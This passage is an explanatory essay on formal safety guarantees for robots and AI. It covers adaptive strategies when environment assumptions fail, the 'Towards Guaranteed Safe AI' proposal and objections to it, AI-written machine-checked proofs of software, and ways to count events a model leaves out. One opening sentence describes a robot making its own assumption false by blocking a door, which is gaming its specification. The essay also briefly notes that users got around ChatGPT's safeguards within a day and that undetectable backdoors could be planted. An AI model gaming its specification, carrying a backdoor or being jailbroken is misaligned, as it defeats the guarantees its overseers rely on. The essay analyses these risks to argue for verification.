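- The robot may make an assumption false itself, for example by standing where it stops a door from opening. The tenant who changes his phone number to avoid paying the rent uses the same trick.

Earlier researchers dealt with the last fault by requiring graceful strategies, which always leave the environment a way to fulfil every assumption. Others designed strategies that achieve as many goals as possible when some assumptions fail, but they still treated the environment as an adversary. Combining the two approaches directly takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of assumptions and goals.

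### Adapting when an assumption fails

Krishna and colleagues let the robot learn which assumptions hold. Before the robot starts, their program computes a library of graceful strategies, one for each set of doors that might keep opening. Each strategy covers as many rooms as those doors allow. An apartment with three doors needs eight strategies, and one with ten doors needs 1,024. While the robot works, monitors estimate which doors will keep opening. At each step, the robot draws a strategy at random from the library and is more likely to draw one that fits the estimates.

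"The door keeps opening" is a liveness property, so no finite record can prove or refute it. The monitor therefore gives a number between 0 and 1. If there is a limit on the time between openings, even an unknown one, this number approaches 1 for a door that keeps opening and 0 for one that doesn't. Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot will settle on the right strategy for the doors that keep opening, with probability one. In theory this could take exponentially long, but in their tests it took a few hundred steps.

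A coin game shows what the robot gains. In each round, Eve picks heads or tails, and Adam sees her choice before he picks a side or sits out. Eve wants infinitely many matches on heads and infinitely many on tails, assuming that Adam keeps picking both. Any strategy that guarantees this against every Adam must eventually stick to heads until Adam picks heads, then to tails until he picks tails, and so on. If Adam stops picking heads but keeps picking tails, Eve can wait on heads forever without another match and still meet her specification, because Adam has broken the assumption. An adaptive Eve learns to pick tails and keeps matching him.

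This result replaces the original assumptions with a weaker one about the environment. As long as the robot's strategy is graceful, the strategy must not affect which doors keep opening. An ordinary automatic door violates this assumption because it opens only when something approaches. The guarantee also concerns the long run. It suits a robot that can clean a missed room tomorrow, but not a robot still learning that might hit a child, unless every strategy in the library is already safe. The monitors track only the listed assumptions, so they would not help with a hazard that nobody had thought of.

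### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The largest dispute about missing histories concerns a proposal to give powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
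- **A verifier** checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

The guarantee does not depend on how developers trained the system or on whether anyone understands its inner workings. But the definition requires the world model to cover every possible future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little.

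Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day after its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without its trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models, but a bridge must withstand far fewer kinds of event than an AI system that talks to millions of people.

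They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from science |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
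| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels. For example, designers might model a robot's sensors very rigorously and the people around it much less so.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody will ever build an adequate model of an economy, an ecosystem or a conversation, and they give three replies.

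They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The same formula applied to departures, and we can combine the two. If the policy departs from its strategy with probability at most 1/100,000 per step, and the model is wrong with at most the same probability, the agent stays safe for a thousand steps with probability at least 0.98. But we still have to find ε, and a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to it, for the same reasons that a policy's average training error is a poor guide to its probability of departure. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) likewise concludes that we cannot infer safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory, planning or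 execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Their second reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself rely on an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to predict at all. But a planner needs only one course of action that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might happen. A model that is accurate enough for planning may therefore not be adequate for verification.

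Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing relies on assumptions too, since other drivers may start to drive more aggressively after a self-driving car has completed a million safe miles. But a test in real traffic can reveal problems nobody thought of, while a proof can only cover what its model contains. The two methods therefore miss different problems, which is a reason to use both.

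People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring it to check them all. This avoids predicting what people will do, but designers then face the same choice as at the crossroads, between a car that may wait forever and a guarantee that relies on the other driver giving way. The choice is even harder for a chatbot, because if its users may do anything with an answer, almost any useful answer leads to harm in some history.

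A better model of physics would not remove this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws could not establish whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

Based on the evidence so far, I think the objection is strong against guarantees for unrestricted agents but weak against guarantees for systems with a narrow task and a controlled environment.

 

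### Proofs about code have become much cheaper

Since 2024, the clearest progress has been on the verifier. In late 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* described a test of 113 tasks in which models had to write programs and proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code compiled on only 12.5% of them. In February 2026, the company Theorem announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook into Lean from Rocq, another proof language, and verified the translation. People spent about two working days on the project, which would have taken an estimated 2.75 years by hand.

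Theorem then worked with Anthropic on real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks, while verification had historically taken experts years.

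The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into exact statements that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote proofs, which Rocq checked. Claude also patched the bugs it found. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, mentions one in an image decoder that ordinary tests could easily miss, because it took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger.

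Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work even though they make things up, because a small, trustworthy program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones. The model can then try again.

Here the program is the strategy, and its possible inputs are the environment's moves. The proofs cover every history in the model, far more than anyone could test. But the model contains only single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs, other entry points, or bugs that give a wrong answer without a crash or a failed assertion.

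A verified program can be open to attack even when its proofs hold, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) shows. The paper describes 105 million test runs of another verified program, a version of the compression library zlib. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that the program runs on.

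Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the zlib bugs support it.

Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI are now working on software. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, co-founded &Truth, a start-up that hopes to verify programs in hours or days. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must still specify how a program should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

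World models are much less advanced. In February 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* still described agents that learn formally checkable models of their surroundings as a future goal, though it cited early work on measuring how far such models differ from reality. Easily produced proofs could already make a shield's code more trustworthy, but they could not show that the boat's shield has the right model of the river.

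### Counting the events a model leaves out

Both sides agree that a proof holds only within its model, so more proofs will not settle the dispute. They disagree about whether a model of an open environment can include nearly everything relevant and still leave the agent free to do useful work. Designers could test this by running a system with a guarantee in its real environment and recording every event that the model does not allow.

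A model that lists the possible next states rules out all the others, so a monitor can detect a ruled-out step as soon as it happens, provided that the sensors register it. This makes such steps easier to count than many other failures. If 3,000 independent and representative runs contain none, designers can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand would contain one. Wrong probabilities in the model take longer to detect because they show up only as a pattern over many runs.

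Designers would also have to measure how much work the system gets done, since a model that allows every history is never wrong but may leave the agent with no safe action. For example, the robot with a delayed shield collected about 40% fewer treasures.

Supporters of the proposal would have a strong case if surprises stayed rare and the systems stayed useful as researchers moved from software to warehouses, public roads, and then agents that deal with strangers. If designers could avoid surprises only by making the systems almost useless, the sceptics would be right about those environments. Counting surprises cannot settle the question for very rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that an event occurs in fewer than one run in ten million, designers would need about 30 million runs without one, in an environment that stayed the same throughout.
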